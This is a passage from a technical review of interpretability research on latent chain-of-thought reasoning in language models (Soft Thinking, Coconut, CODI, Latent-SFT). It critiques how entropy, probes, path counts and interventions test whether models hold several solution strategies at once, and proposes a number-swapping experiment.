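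Entropy is a poor measure of whether several strategies remain open, though computing it doesn't require a list of candidates. The last layer's hidden state is used to predict the next token, which may be the same under different strategies. In the company problem, a semicolon can follow either "180" or "40". A model that had mixed the two numbers could predict the semicolon with near certainty, so the entropy would be close to zero while both numbers were still in the state. High entropy in the middle layers is also ambiguous, because projecting their hidden states gives a spread-out distribution even for ordinary written reasoning.

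Following named candidates avoids this problem. If $C$ is the list of candidates and $p_c$ is the probability that projection gives to candidate $c$, its share is

$$q_c = \frac{p_c}{\sum_{c' \in C} p_{c'}}$$

If the shares of 180 and 40 go from 50% each to 99% and 1%, the model has probably committed to 180. But shares don't show the candidates' total probability. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.003 give shares of 57% and 43%, even though almost all the probability is on other tokens.

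### Mixtures in models without latent training

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested how far up the layers Soft Thinking's mixtures persist. They ran QwQ-32B, which has 64 layers, with Soft Thinking and with ordinary written reasoning. Every 50 tokens, they projected the hidden states at five layers and calculated the entropy. The two profiles were almost identical, with high entropy in the early and middle layers and almost none at the last. The researchers had expected Soft Thinking to show higher entropy throughout if the model was keeping several continuations open. The paper gives two sample sizes for these curves, five problems and 500, but it also includes curves for complete datasets.

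The two runs produce different texts, so Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also changed one token at a time. At a given point in a Soft Thinking run, they computed the hidden states once from the mixture and once from the embedding of its most probable token, keeping everything before that point the same. The cosine similarity between the two sets of hidden states averaged 0.996. The projected distributions were also close, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ, 0 if they are identical) of at most about 0.1, and about 0.0001 in the middle layers. They concluded that the mixture collapses to a single token within the first few layers.

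However, there was very little mixture to lose. As noted earlier, the weights averaged only 0.18 nats of entropy, or about a 95.5-to-4.5 split between two tokens. If the two embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, the cosine between this mixture and its top token is

$$\frac{0.955}{\sqrt{0.955^2 + 0.045^2}} = 0.999$$

The two inputs would therefore be almost identical before the first layer, so a similarity of 0.996 in later layers is little evidence of collapse. The standard deviation of the entropy was 0.34 nats, nearly twice the mean, so most mixtures were probably purer than average and a few were much more even. With an even split, the cosine between the inputs would be 0.71. The more even mixtures are the ones where alternatives could have survived, so it would help to see their results separately.

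Rizvi-Martel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the experiment with equal weights on the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens, and the hidden states still became nearly the same as those for the top token alone. This is much better evidence, because equal weights don't indicate which token ranked first, so the model must have inferred it from the context. But when a model gives one token a much higher probability than the rest, the other tokens are often implausible and so easy to drop. A test of rival strategies would need positions where two openings are about equally likely.

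The collapse is also incomplete. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, QwQ-32B's accuracy was 96.8% with ordinary Soft Thinking and 94.0% with equal weights on three tokens, using the same stopping rule. Its reasoning grew from about 4,000 tokens to 5,400. If the layers had removed the extra tokens completely, neither accuracy nor length should have changed much.

To find out where the collapse comes from, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues mixed equal amounts of randomly chosen tokens and gave them to Pythia-1B, a model with public copies from many points in its training. The entropy fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens they mixed. It stayed high in a copy with random weights, and it fell gradually over the course of training. They concluded that training on next-token prediction makes a model commit to one option. The experiment shows that training makes the model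 confident about the next token, but the model could reach the same confident prediction from several of the mixed tokens.

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, by Wu and colleagues, provides a different kind of evidence for the collapse. Plain Soft Thinking generally scored below written reasoning in its mathematics, science and programming tests. If the most probable token dominates each mixture, Soft Thinking is close to greedy decoding and loses the variety that sampling provides.

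*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* shows how much variety Soft Thinking can lose. When a GPT-2 trained on GSM8K-Aug wrote out its solutions, it answered 47.5% of GSM8K problems correctly with one attempt and 89.5% at least once in 512 attempts. With Soft Thinking, the share rose only from 48.4% to 48.5%, because the reasoning was the same every time and only the answer could vary. Randomising the weights of the mixtures, as Wu and colleagues propose, raised the figure for 512 attempts to 81.6%. If a fixed run of mixtures had preserved a correct path alongside a wrong one, it should have produced the right answer at least occasionally.

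The same paper also has a result that doesn't fit a complete collapse. In this experiment, a model trained on written reasoning received the position-by-position average of the embeddings of two correct written solutions to the same problem. The two solutions had the same number of steps and the same number of tokens in each step. Across 10,000 such pairs, the model answered correctly 99.99% of the time, compared with 100% for a single solution. When the second solution came from a different problem, accuracy fell to 44.33%, so the model wasn't simply ignoring half of the mixture. But two solutions that match so closely probably share many tokens, including the final result, and those shared tokens may have been enough for the model to answer correctly.

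### Coconut after fine-tuning

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tracked named candidates in trained models on ProsQA. They projected each latent state onto the vocabulary, sorted all the names in the problem into four groups, and calculated each group's share of the total across those names. In the first section's example, where Rex is a dax, "wug" is the correct next step, "zug" is a wrong neighbour, "blicket" is the final answer, and "gorple" is one of the other names.

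In a GPT-2 trained on written solutions, the correct next step had the largest share early on, and the final answer overtook it only at the last step. In a GPT-2 fine-tuned with Coconut, the final answer dominated from the first step onward. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues infer that the Coconut model finds the answer while it reads the question and then copies it from one latent state to the next. Consistent with this, removing the latent states leaves accuracy almost unchanged. The entropy at Coconut's latent positions was also close to zero in every layer, while at the positions of written steps it stayed high until about the eighth or ninth layer.

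This can be reconciled with Hao and colleagues' finding of several candidates after the first latent state. They made Coconut switch to words, which forces the model to produce a next step whether or not it was using one. Projecting the latent state directly does not force the model to produce a step.

On the 17 test problems that Coconut solved only with its latent states, the final answer's share was much lower, at about 25% to 35%. But names that were neither the answer nor a possible next step made up about 70%, which doesn't look like a search over neighbours either.

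On PrOntoQA, too, a spread of probability may not mean that the answers are competing. Just before the latent phase, the fine-tuned Coconut model gave the correct label about 93% of the probability shared by "true" and "false". This fell to about 60% during the latent phase and recovered afterwards. Someone who measured only the latent positions might therefore conclude that both answers were competing.

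### Small models trained from scratch

The pattern differed in two-layer models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on the simplified ProsQA task with 40 tokens. The correct next step usually had the largest share, but wrong neighbours kept a substantial one, and the shares shifted along the path from one latent state to the next. Entropy was higher at the latent positions than at the positions of written steps, the reverse of what they found in the fine-tuned model.

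Models that learned to write out their solutions before training with latent states showed a similar pattern, with slightly more probability on the correct step. Learning to choose one written step at a time therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a model from later spreading its probability across alternatives.

This is good evidence that a trained state can represent several possible next steps. It is weaker evidence that the model explores them all, because the shares could also reflect uncertainty about a single choice, as could the dot products that Zhu and colleagues measured.

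On three-step problems, models trained from scratch showed the gradual shift along the path when they had two or four layers. With eight or twelve layers, the final answer appeared early and the intermediate steps did not. This result, from the appendix of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' paper, suggests that extra depth can lead to shortcuts, although they conclude that it doesn't. The fine-tuned GPT-2 also had twelve layers, so part of its contrast with the two-layer models may come from depth rather than pretraining.

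Width had a clearer effect, as the removal tests on two-layer models suggested. The table adds four-layer models and shows how many percentage points latent states added to accuracy.

| Width | Gain with 2 layers | Gain with 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 128 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 256 | 48.2 | 6.0 |
| 384 | 33.8 | 57.8 |
| 768 | 64.7 | 80.2 |

The gain from latent states jumped between widths of 128 and 256 for models with two layers, and between 256 and 384 for models with four. Adding layers didn't make up for a lack of width. At width 64, going from two layers to twelve raised accuracy only from 64.9% to 68.3%, and latent states never added more than 3 points.

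A rough calculation shows why a superposition might need width. Suppose a state is an equal sum of six node vectors with random directions, scaled to length 1. Its dot product with any of the six is about $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41. Its dot product with a node that isn't in the sum varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width, which gives 0.125 at width 64 and 0.036 at width 768. Suppose a node counts as present when its dot product exceeds a threshold halfway between 0 and 0.41. Out of 20 absent nodes, about one on average would wrongly count as present at width 64, but almost never any at width 768.

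Trained models can arrange their vectors better than this, since 40 tokens fit at right angles in 64 dimensions, but they also need room for each link's source and target. The attention heads may matter as much as the latent states. With eight heads, as in the depth experiments, each head in a model of width 64 compares vectors of eight numbers, so it may not reliably match a state with the right links. The width experiments measured accuracy, not the shares of competing nodes, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

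### Competing answers on StrategyQA

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li and colleagues followed competing answers instead of competing next steps. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require unstated facts, such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal would. For each question, they sampled several complete runs of a Coconut or CODI model and kept only the questions that received both answers. At each latent step $t$, they estimated the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and took the smaller one:

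$$SS(t) = \min\bigl(p_Y(t),\, p_N(t)\bigr)$$

This score is 0.5 if the two answers are equally likely and close to 0 if one of them dominates.

Li and colleagues estimated the probabilities in two ways. They made the model answer from the current step with a fixed phrase, such as "The answer is", and compared its probabilities for the two answers. The score was low at every step, so by this measure the model had committed to one answer early in the latent phase. They also applied a probe to the latent state, which gave much higher scores that dropped only at the last step. CODI's scores were higher than Coconut's. Li and colleagues concluded that a model's output can favour one answer early while its latent states still contain support for the other.

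The probe result is hard to interpret because a probe that can't read the state also scores 0.5. The drop at the end might mean that the model has committed, or just that the last latent state is the first one the probe can read. Reporting how accurately the probe predicts the final answer at each step would help distinguish these possibilities.

Li and colleagues also describe the probe in two ways. In the main text, it is a fixed context that turns a state into next-token probabilities, while in the appendix it is a simple classifier trained separately for each step. If it was a classifier, the sampling would affect its score. Coconut and CODI normally compute the same latent states every time, so identical states would have carried both labels unless the runs also introduced randomness into the latent phase. The classifier could then do no better than output the frequency of each label.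 Li and colleagues sometimes balanced the two labels, which would push the score towards 0.5 whatever the states contained.

The low scores from the fixed phrase are easier to accept, because a model that has committed to one answer can easily still produce the other when sampled repeatedly. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, twenty sampled answers will include at least one "no" 64% of the time.

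The larger limitation for this test is that "yes" and "no" are answers, not strategies. Both strategies in the company problem lead to 360, so a model could keep both open until the end and still have only one likely answer. Li and colleagues did not apply the score to GSM8K, because sampled answers to its problems rarely fall into two clear groups.

### Models trained to produce mixtures

The most direct claim that a language model reasons along several paths at once comes from Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*. Their method, Latent-SFT, uses a weighted sum of token embeddings as its latent state, like Soft Thinking, but trains the model to choose useful weights. It works in two phases:

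1. An encoder reads a written solution in short segments, usually of two or four tokens in the arithmetic experiments. After each segment, it outputs a distribution over the vocabulary, which sets the weights of one mixture. The encoder trains together with a language model that has to write the rest of the solution from the question and the mixtures so far.
2. The language model learns to produce these distributions itself, without seeing the written solution. Random noise in the targets keeps it from memorising exact weights.

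The resulting models were more accurate than written reasoning on three math benchmarks. With Llama 3.2 1B and two-token segments, Latent-SFT scored 52.4% on GSM8K, compared with 49.4% for written reasoning, and used about 13 latent states instead of 70 tokens. Accuracy fell to 41.1% when raw hidden states replaced the mixtures. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.8% on MATH500, against 73.8% for written reasoning. Its lead on the harder AIME 2024 competition was only 1.5 points. The written AIME solutions averaged 4,016 tokens under a limit of about 4,000, so many of them were probably cut off.

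To count paths, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to the GSM8K test problems. They divided each solution into segments and matched these to the latent states in order. For solution $m$ and latent state $t$, let $a_{m,t}$ be the total probability that the state gives to the tokens in the matching segment, counting only its 100 most probable tokens. The score of a solution over $T$ states is

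$$s_m = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log a_{m,t}$$

with a small constant added to $a_{m,t}$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A softmax turns the scores into shares $P_m$, and the effective number of paths is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_m P_m \log P_m\Bigr)$$

This number is 1 if one solution has the entire share and 2 if two solutions each have half. Deng and colleagues found the equivalent of three to four paths on average. The second-best solution had more than 0.6 times the share of the best.

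These numbers don't show that the model was following three or four strategies. The first reason is that the score averages over the latent states, which can make a consistent preference look like an almost even competition. Suppose the segments of one solution get a probability of 0.5 in each of 12 states, and those of another get 0.3. The shares are then 62.5% and 37.5%, which gives an $N_{\text{eff}}$ of 1.94. If each state counts as separate evidence, the log probabilities should be added instead. That would favour the first solution by $(0.5/0.3)^{12}$, or about 460 to 1, and give an $N_{\text{eff}}$ of 1.02.

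The solutions also overlap heavily. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The reference solution is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, and GPT-5 offered 3 + 4 = 7 and (16 − 7) × 2 = 18. Both contain 16, 3, 4, 2 and 18, so a state containing only the numbers in the question could support both. Deng and colleagues allow for some overlap by treating only $N_{\text{eff}}$ values above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning. They equate 1.7 with a 70-to-30 split, but that split gives 1.84, and 1.7 corresponds to about 78 to 22. A better threshold would be based on $N_{\text{eff}}$ for a model known to follow a single solution.

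The training also favours a single solution, because each target distribution comes from one written solution. Deng and colleagues confirm that the mixtures compress that solution. A state's most probable tokens usually include more than one token from the matching segment. Several tokens in a mixture can therefore have meaningful probability because they belong to the same equation.

*MUX* makes this kind of superposition explicit. It trains each latent state to represent a span of consecutive tokens as a weighted sum whose weights encode the tokens' order. For example, if the weight halved at each position, the tokens in "40 + 60" would have weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and sorting them by weight would restore the sequence. This would also work for repeated tokens. In "60 + 60", the token "60" would have a weight of 5/7, which can only come from the first and third positions (4/7 + 1/7).

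All three tokens belong to the same equation, so this superposition doesn't show whether the model holds rival strategies. *MUX* also reports parallel exploration on problems that require search, which is more relevant. But that result doesn't show that the same models carry several strategies in arithmetic, where their targets are consecutive pieces of one solution.

### Training on several valid solutions

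Suleymanzade and colleagues, who also developed MUX, ran the 2026 experiments mentioned in the first section, in which Coconut and CODI gained nothing from additional valid solutions. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* repeats the test for CODI with GPT-2, using several correct solutions sampled from a model that writes out its reasoning. The table gives averages over three arithmetic datasets and three harder mathematical ones.

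| Training of CODI | Arithmetic, Pass@1 / Pass@512 (%) | Harder mathematics, Pass@1 / Pass@512 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0 / 52.3 | 3.8 / 28.4 |
| Several solutions per problem | 27.4 / 52.0 | 3.5 / 37.0 |

On arithmetic, the extra solutions again brought no benefit. On the harder problems, Pass@512 rose by 8.6 points although Pass@1 fell slightly. CODI's latent states are the same for every attempt, so the extra correct answers came from sampling different text after the same states. The states may now have supported more than one way of solving the problem. Alternatively, training on varied solutions may only have made the model less certain of its answers, which would also lower Pass@1 and raise Pass@512.

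The paper's own method, RDD, learns a distribution over whole sequences of latent states and draws a new sequence for each attempt, rather than trying to fit several solutions into one sequence. On the harder problems, this gave a Pass@512 of 39.8%. When the same model reused one sampled sequence for all 512 attempts at a problem, it still reached 38.5%, and the difference on arithmetic was 0.7 points. Most of the variety in its answers therefore came from sampling text after the latent states, even though RDD was designed to produce that variety by varying the states.

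### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. A model that can find the answer to a ProsQA problem while reading the question does not need to keep several paths open afterwards. Arithmetic leaves more work for the latent phase. When Li and colleagues stopped models early, the share of problems answered correctly at one or more steps levelled off within a few steps on CommonsenseQA but often kept rising until the sixth on GSM8K. Arithmetic tasks may still allow shortcuts. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* argues that early values disappear in CODI because the model must fit a written solution into a few latent states when the answer depends mainly on the last inputs.

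The models are also trained to do different things. Fine-tuned Coconut only has to make the remaining text predictable, so copying the final answer forward works well. The small models trained from scratch have to name the next node after each additional latent state, which makes their uncertainty about neighbours visible. Latent-SFT and MUX are trained to reproduce mixtures of tokens, so finding mixtures in their states is expected. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues didn't test either method, so their negative results for Soft Thinking and fine-tuned Coconut don't contradict the claims made for Latent-SFT and MUX.

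The measures would give different results for the same state. Suppose a model has just computed its first latent state for the company problem. The table compares what each measure would show if that state contained both strategies or only one.

| Measure | Both strategies | One strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the last layer | Low if both lead to the same next token | Low, or high if the wording is uncertain |
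| Shares of 180 and 40 | Divided between the two | Almost all on one |
| Smaller probability of two possible answers | Near 0, because both lead to 360 | Near 0 if the model is confident |
| Effective number of paths | Near 2 | Also near 2 if the solutions share most of their tokens |

Only the shares of 180 and 40 clearly distinguish the two cases, but they would also be divided if the model hadn't yet decided how to begin. Ruling that out requires following the later quantities, 240 employees and the remaining 60%, into the next states.

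## Intervening on a state to see whether each candidate is used

To find out whether a model uses a candidate, researchers have to change the state that contains it and observe what the model does next. Suppose a model's later latent states for the company problem contained both 240 and the remaining 60%. The model could have computed these from the 180 and 40 in its first latent state, or from the question without using that state. Decoding can't distinguish these cases because it only reads the state. Editing the question can't either, because that also changes everything else the model computes.

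The least specific intervention deletes the whole state, for example by setting all its values to zero. If the answer changes, it depended on something in the state, but that could be 180, 40 or just the number of employees. Replacing the state with one from another problem tests a more specific prediction, that the later numbers should move towards those of the other problem. But both interventions change the two candidates together, so separating them requires weakening the direction that represents one candidate and leaving the rest of the state alone.

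### Suppressing one rhyme word and inserting another

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known intervention on competing candidates in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most probable second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

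Researchers trained a separate network to imitate part of the model so that they could see what it was computing. The network has 30 million units called features, many of which become active for a recognisable concept. At the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words before the rhyme to fit. They also suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green". This made "green" a likely last word, but only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the inserted word 70% of the time. One of the lines they print as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent some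 of the word's meaning as well as the word.

This is good evidence that the model uses the word at the line break, because changing it affects the whole line and not just the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model was following two plans. "Habit" was already active before the intervention, which suggests two plans, but the model had also activated features for the sound of "grab it", which promote words that rhyme with it. Without "rabbit", the model may just have used the next rhyme.

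The "green" experiment makes this second explanation more plausible. The model wrote towards "green" in poems where it had probably never considered the word, so a word can determine how a line ends without having been part of an earlier plan. To show that the model was using "habit" alongside "rabbit", an experiment would have to suppress "habit" alone and find that the original line changed. The "rabbit" experiment therefore supports the content version of the claim for both words, but the use version only for "rabbit". The two words are also alternative endings, so they are more like different answers than different strategies for reaching the same answer.

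The method has other limits. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which pushes the model away from a word rather than just removing it. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successful ones.

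Later work on other models shows that the intervention was necessary because a probe can read information that a model doesn't use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three model families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three, a linear probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal grew with model size. They then used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break, starting at around layer 30.

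Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree in *What's the plan?*, because they could change the rhyme in many models by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states. But a model can respond to an added vector even if it normally gets the same information from somewhere else. Steering therefore shows that a direction can affect the output, but researchers have to remove the direction to show that the model normally depends on it.

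### Deleting latent states and following the effect

Li and colleagues' *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, which includes the StrategyQA experiment on commitment, also reports what happens when single latent states are set to zero. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's with the same base model. In several models, the answer was most sensitive to a state in the middle of the sequence.

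Zero is an unusual value for a latent state, so the researchers tried five other replacements on CODI with Llama: the average of all latent states, the average for that position, and three versions with random noise. The sensitive positions stayed the same, although weaker changes flipped fewer answers.

Li and colleagues also measured which later steps felt the effect. After deleting state $t$, they made the model answer from a later step $s$ and compared its predictions for each token of the correct answer with those from an undisturbed run. The influence of $t$ on $s$ is

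$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\ell^{(s)} \,\|\, \tilde{p}_\ell^{(s)}\bigr)\right]$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $p_\ell^{(s)}$ and $\tilde{p}_\ell^{(s)}$ are the predictions for token $\ell$ without and with the deletion, and the average runs over all problems.

In models that wrote out their reasoning, at least 60% of the influence was between neighbouring steps. Six steps form 15 pairs, 5 of them neighbours, so evenly spread influence would give 33%. Influence in the latent models was much less local. In Coconut, early states often had their strongest effect on the last step.

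The comparison is somewhat uneven because, in the written solutions, Li and colleagues changed only the hidden state at the last token of each step, so the model could still read the step's other tokens. A long-range effect in the latent models is also ambiguous. If the answer tokens can attend to state $t$ directly, deleting that state can change the answer at step $s$ without changing the latent states in between.

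Li and colleagues suggest that rival solutions might share their early computation and separate later. Their influence measure can't test this, because it produces only one number for each pair of steps. In the company problem, deleting the first state would remove 180, 40 and everything else in it, so its influence on the third step would be high whether the model lost 240, the remaining 60% or both. Their influence graphs also show only the strongest arrow leaving each step, so a state that fed two later computations would appear to feed one.

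### Changing latent states to improve answers

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* describes changes that move latent states in a particular direction and are smaller than deleting them. The experiments used Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how different changes affected the answers. Its last column gives the change in the log probability of a target answer, where +1 means the answer became about 2.7 times as likely.

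| Change to the latent states | Answers changed (%) | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all of them | 10.7 | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7 | −0.12 |
| Turn an early state towards an answer | 21.5 | +0.85 |
| Move an early state along the gradient for the target answer | 24.1 | +1.02 |
| Use all the latent states from another problem | 2.5 | −0.05 |

The two targeted edits changed at least twice as many answers as removing every latent state did. Almost 90% of the answers stayed the same without any latent states, so the edits must often have introduced a new influence on the answer, rather than just strengthening or weakening something it already depended on. As with steering towards a rhyme, this shows that the states can control the answer but not that they normally do.

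The paper interprets the last row as the transfer of a reasoning plan, because 48.3% of these cases shifted towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% when the researchers swapped written reasoning. It doesn't define this percentage precisely. If the 48.3% measures how often the other problem's answer became more likely, chance alone would give about 50%. If it is a share of only the answers that changed, it amounts to about 1.2% of all problems. Swapping written reasoning changed 95.0% of the answers, so the latent states had very little effect by comparison.

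The researchers then used their probe results to look for edits that improve accuracy. For one edit, they trained a linear map to predict the hidden state at the end of a written reasoning step from the corresponding latent states, then turned the average of the last two latent states towards the map's prediction. Another edit turned the second latent state towards the final latent state of a similar training problem, and a third moved the second latent state along a gradient. A fourth pulled states towards the embeddings of likely tokens, and a fifth lowered a learned score that normally falls as the model approaches its answer.

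All five edits improved accuracy on GSM8K, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, or 5 to 24 more correct answers out of 1,319. The largest gain was for Coconut with Qwen3-8B, from 50.4% to 52.2%. The edits also improved accuracy in every test on GSM-Hard and SVAMP, and by 0.4 to 1.5 points on StrategyQA.

Such consistent gains are unlikely to be pure noise, but the paper reports no comparison with random directions of equal size. Without one, it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the chosen direction. There are two further problems:

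- For Coconut with Qwen3-8B, the validation scores used to choose the strength of each edit are the same as the reported GSM8K scores. The researchers may therefore have chosen the settings on the test problems, which would exaggerate the gains. They reused these settings for the other models, so those results should be less affected.
- The gradient edit increases the probability of the correct answer, and the paper doesn't explain what replaces that answer when the model doesn't have it.

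None of the five edits separates one strategy from another. The map's target is the hidden state after a single written step, so the edit could improve the answer by strengthening the only strategy in the state.

### Carrying a strategy from one problem to another

In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) built six kinds of synthetic problem, each with three known procedures for solving it. For 3x + 6 = 21, one procedure subtracts first and gets 3x = 15, while another divides first and gets x + 2 = 7. They trained ordinary language models on written solutions that used the three procedures equally often.

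Linear probes could usually identify the procedure from the models' hidden states. They worked best at positions within a step specific to that procedure. This is unsurprising, because a hidden state after "3x = 15" should reflect that the model subtracted first. The probes' success there doesn't show that the model represented both procedures before it wrote that step.

Altabaa and Lafferty wanted to turn this implicit choice into a variable that they could control. They split the model's behaviour into two parts:

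1. A *router* reads the problem $x$ and produces a probability distribution over a strategy variable $z$, a vector of 64 numbers.
2. The system draws one value of $z$ from this distribution.
3. A *generator* receives the problem and an embedding of $z$ as an extra token, and writes the solution $y$.

Averaged over all values of $z$, the solutions should have the same distribution as those from the original model $p$:

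$$p(y \mid x) \approx \int r(z \mid x)\, g(y \mid x, z)\, dz$$

Here $r$ is the router and $g$ is the generator. The equation holds even if $z$ has no effect, because the generator starts as a copy of the original model and can already write every kind of solution. Standard training failed because it left $z$ with no effect.

Their remedy is to give more weight in the training loss to tokens that are hard for the original model to predict. During training, another network reads a finished solution and infers a value of $z$ that should help the generator reproduce it. If the equation's solution can begin with "3x" or "x" with equal probability, the first token has a surprisal (negative log probability) of 0.69 nats. Most later tokens follow from that choice and have a surprisal near zero. Concentrating the loss on the first token encourages the second network to encode the choice of procedure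 in $z$.

To test whether $z$ had a stable meaning, Altabaa and Lafferty drew a value for one problem, reused it on another of the same kind, and measured how often the two solutions followed the same procedure. With two Qwen2.5 models, the new training method did well on this test and standard training did not. A generator that always used the same procedure would also score perfectly, and their measure of fidelity would not detect this because it checks only whether solutions are valid. But their plots show the values of $z$ for different procedures separating during training, so the generator probably did not use a single procedure.

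The experiment is about choosing among strategies, not holding several in one state. The router assigns probabilities to several procedures, but each run draws one value of $z$ and writes one solution. Also, training added the strategy variable, so the variable's effect on the generator doesn't show that the original model's hidden states worked the same way.

### Removing one solution and looking for the other

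None of these experiments removed a number from one solution and then looked for the later numbers of another. The equation above isn't ideal for this, because each solution reaches the answer almost immediately after the step where they differ. A version of the company problem with 500 employees works better. Its two solutions have no intermediate numbers in common:

- The employee solution is 500 × 30/100 = 150; 500 × 10/100 = 50; 150 + 50 = 200; 500 − 200 = 300.
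- The percentage solution is 30 + 10 = 40; 100 − 40 = 60; 500 × 60/100 = 300.

Both lead to 300, so the model could lose either one and still give the right answer. The test therefore has to follow 200, which depends on 150, and 60, which depends on 40. It would go like this:

1. Choose a model whose answers depend on its latent states. Find an early state that contains 150 and 40, and check whether 200 and 60 appear in later states without any intervention.
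2. Find a direction for 150 by averaging states from many problems with that intermediate result and subtracting the average for other results. The 150 should come from different facts, such as 30% of 500, 25% of 600 and 15% of 1,000. Otherwise the direction might also represent the 30%.
3. Remove the direction for 150 from the state, let the model continue, and measure 200 and 60 in the later states.
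4. Do the same for 40.
5. Repeat both tests with random changes of equal size.

If $s$ is the state and $a$ is the direction for 150, scaled to length 1, removal gives

$$s' = s - (s \cdot a)\,a$$

Removing $a$ also weakens 40 if the two directions overlap. Let $b$ be the direction for 40, and suppose that $s = a + b$ and $a \cdot b = 0.3$. Removing $a$ lowers $s \cdot b$ from 1.3 to 0.91. Removing only the part of $a$ that is at right angles to $b$ leaves $s \cdot b$ unchanged.

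Applying the same formula to a random direction as a control would remove almost nothing. A state with 768 dimensions and length 1 typically has a component of about 0.04 along a random direction, compared with 0.71 along each of two perpendicular candidates in an equal mixture. The control should therefore move the state by 0.71, whatever direction it uses. Directions for numbers from other problems would be a better control, because moving the state in a random direction may not affect the model's output.

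### What each result would mean

The table shows the later numbers we would expect under each of three explanations. We assume that the intervention damages nothing else and that the model doesn't restore what researchers removed.

| Removed from the state | Model uses both solutions | Model has committed to the employee solution | State stores only the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 and 60 | 200 | Either or both, computed later |
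| 150 | 60 | Neither | No specific change |
| 40 | 200 | 200 | No specific change |
| 150 and 40 | Neither | Neither | No specific change |
| The 30% from the question | 200 and 60 | 200 | Neither |

The last row helps identify a state that stores only the facts. If the model hasn't yet computed 150 and 40, losing the 30% prevents both solutions. Once it has computed them, neither solution needs the 30%.

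Running the model without an intervention is as important as removing anything, because it shows whether 60 appears while 150 is still present. If 60 appears only after 150 is removed, the model has switched solutions, as may have happened with "habit". This would show that it can fall back on the percentage solution, not that it was using both. If 40 is readable in the state but 60 never appears and removing 40 changes nothing, the state contains a second candidate that the model doesn't use.

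Researchers should compare the scores for 200 and 60 before the softmax, because when 200 loses probability, 60 gains some automatically. If the score for 60 rises, the two solutions were probably competing for a single choice. If it hardly changes, that is evidence for two separate computations.

Swapping numbers would be a stronger test than removing them, because random damage is unlikely to produce a particular new number. If 25% of the employees had got a promotion instead of 30%, the first results would be 125 and 35. Researchers could put one of these into the original state and leave the other candidate alone:

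| Change to the state | Employee solution continues with | Percentage solution continues with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200, then 300 | 60, then 300 |
| 150 becomes 125 | 175, then 325 | 60, then 300 |
| 40 becomes 35 | 200, then 300 | 65, then 325 |

The final answer now also helps distinguish the possibilities. A model using only the employee solution should answer 325 after the first swap and 300 after the second. A model using both solutions should show 175 and 60 together after the first swap, with some support for both 325 and 300 as the answer. If the state stores only the facts, neither swap should produce a matching new result. The basic method can work for a single solution. Cywinski and colleagues put a different intermediate value into CODI's fifth vector, and the model sometimes gave the matching answer.

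### Damaged states and recomputed numbers

An edited state may be unlike anything the model computes in normal use. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, especially for states set to zero. If both 200 and 60 disappear after removing 150, the two solutions might share some information, but the edit may also have broken the model's computation. Random changes of equal size help distinguish these explanations. Researchers can also remove a quarter of the 150 component, then half, then all of it. The result would be more convincing if 200 declined gradually while 60 held steady than if both suddenly collapsed.

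If the model recomputes 150 after we remove it, we could make the opposite error and conclude that it hadn't used the original. Coconut and CODI can attend to the question and to earlier latent states at every step, so the model could restore 150 and go on to 200. Other latent states may also contain copies of 150, as Liang and Pan found for intermediate values in their sequence task. Researchers should therefore check whether 150 returns in the next state, and remove it from all the latent states that contain it.

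Blocking the model's access to the whole question would prevent recomputation, but it would also remove the 500, which both solutions still need for their last step. Blocking only the 30% would be better, because neither solution needs it after the first results. Even this may fail, because later words in the question can contain information about the 30%. Blurring the numbers throughout the question, as Cywinski and colleagues did, is more thorough, but it lowers accuracy sharply even with the original latent vectors in place.

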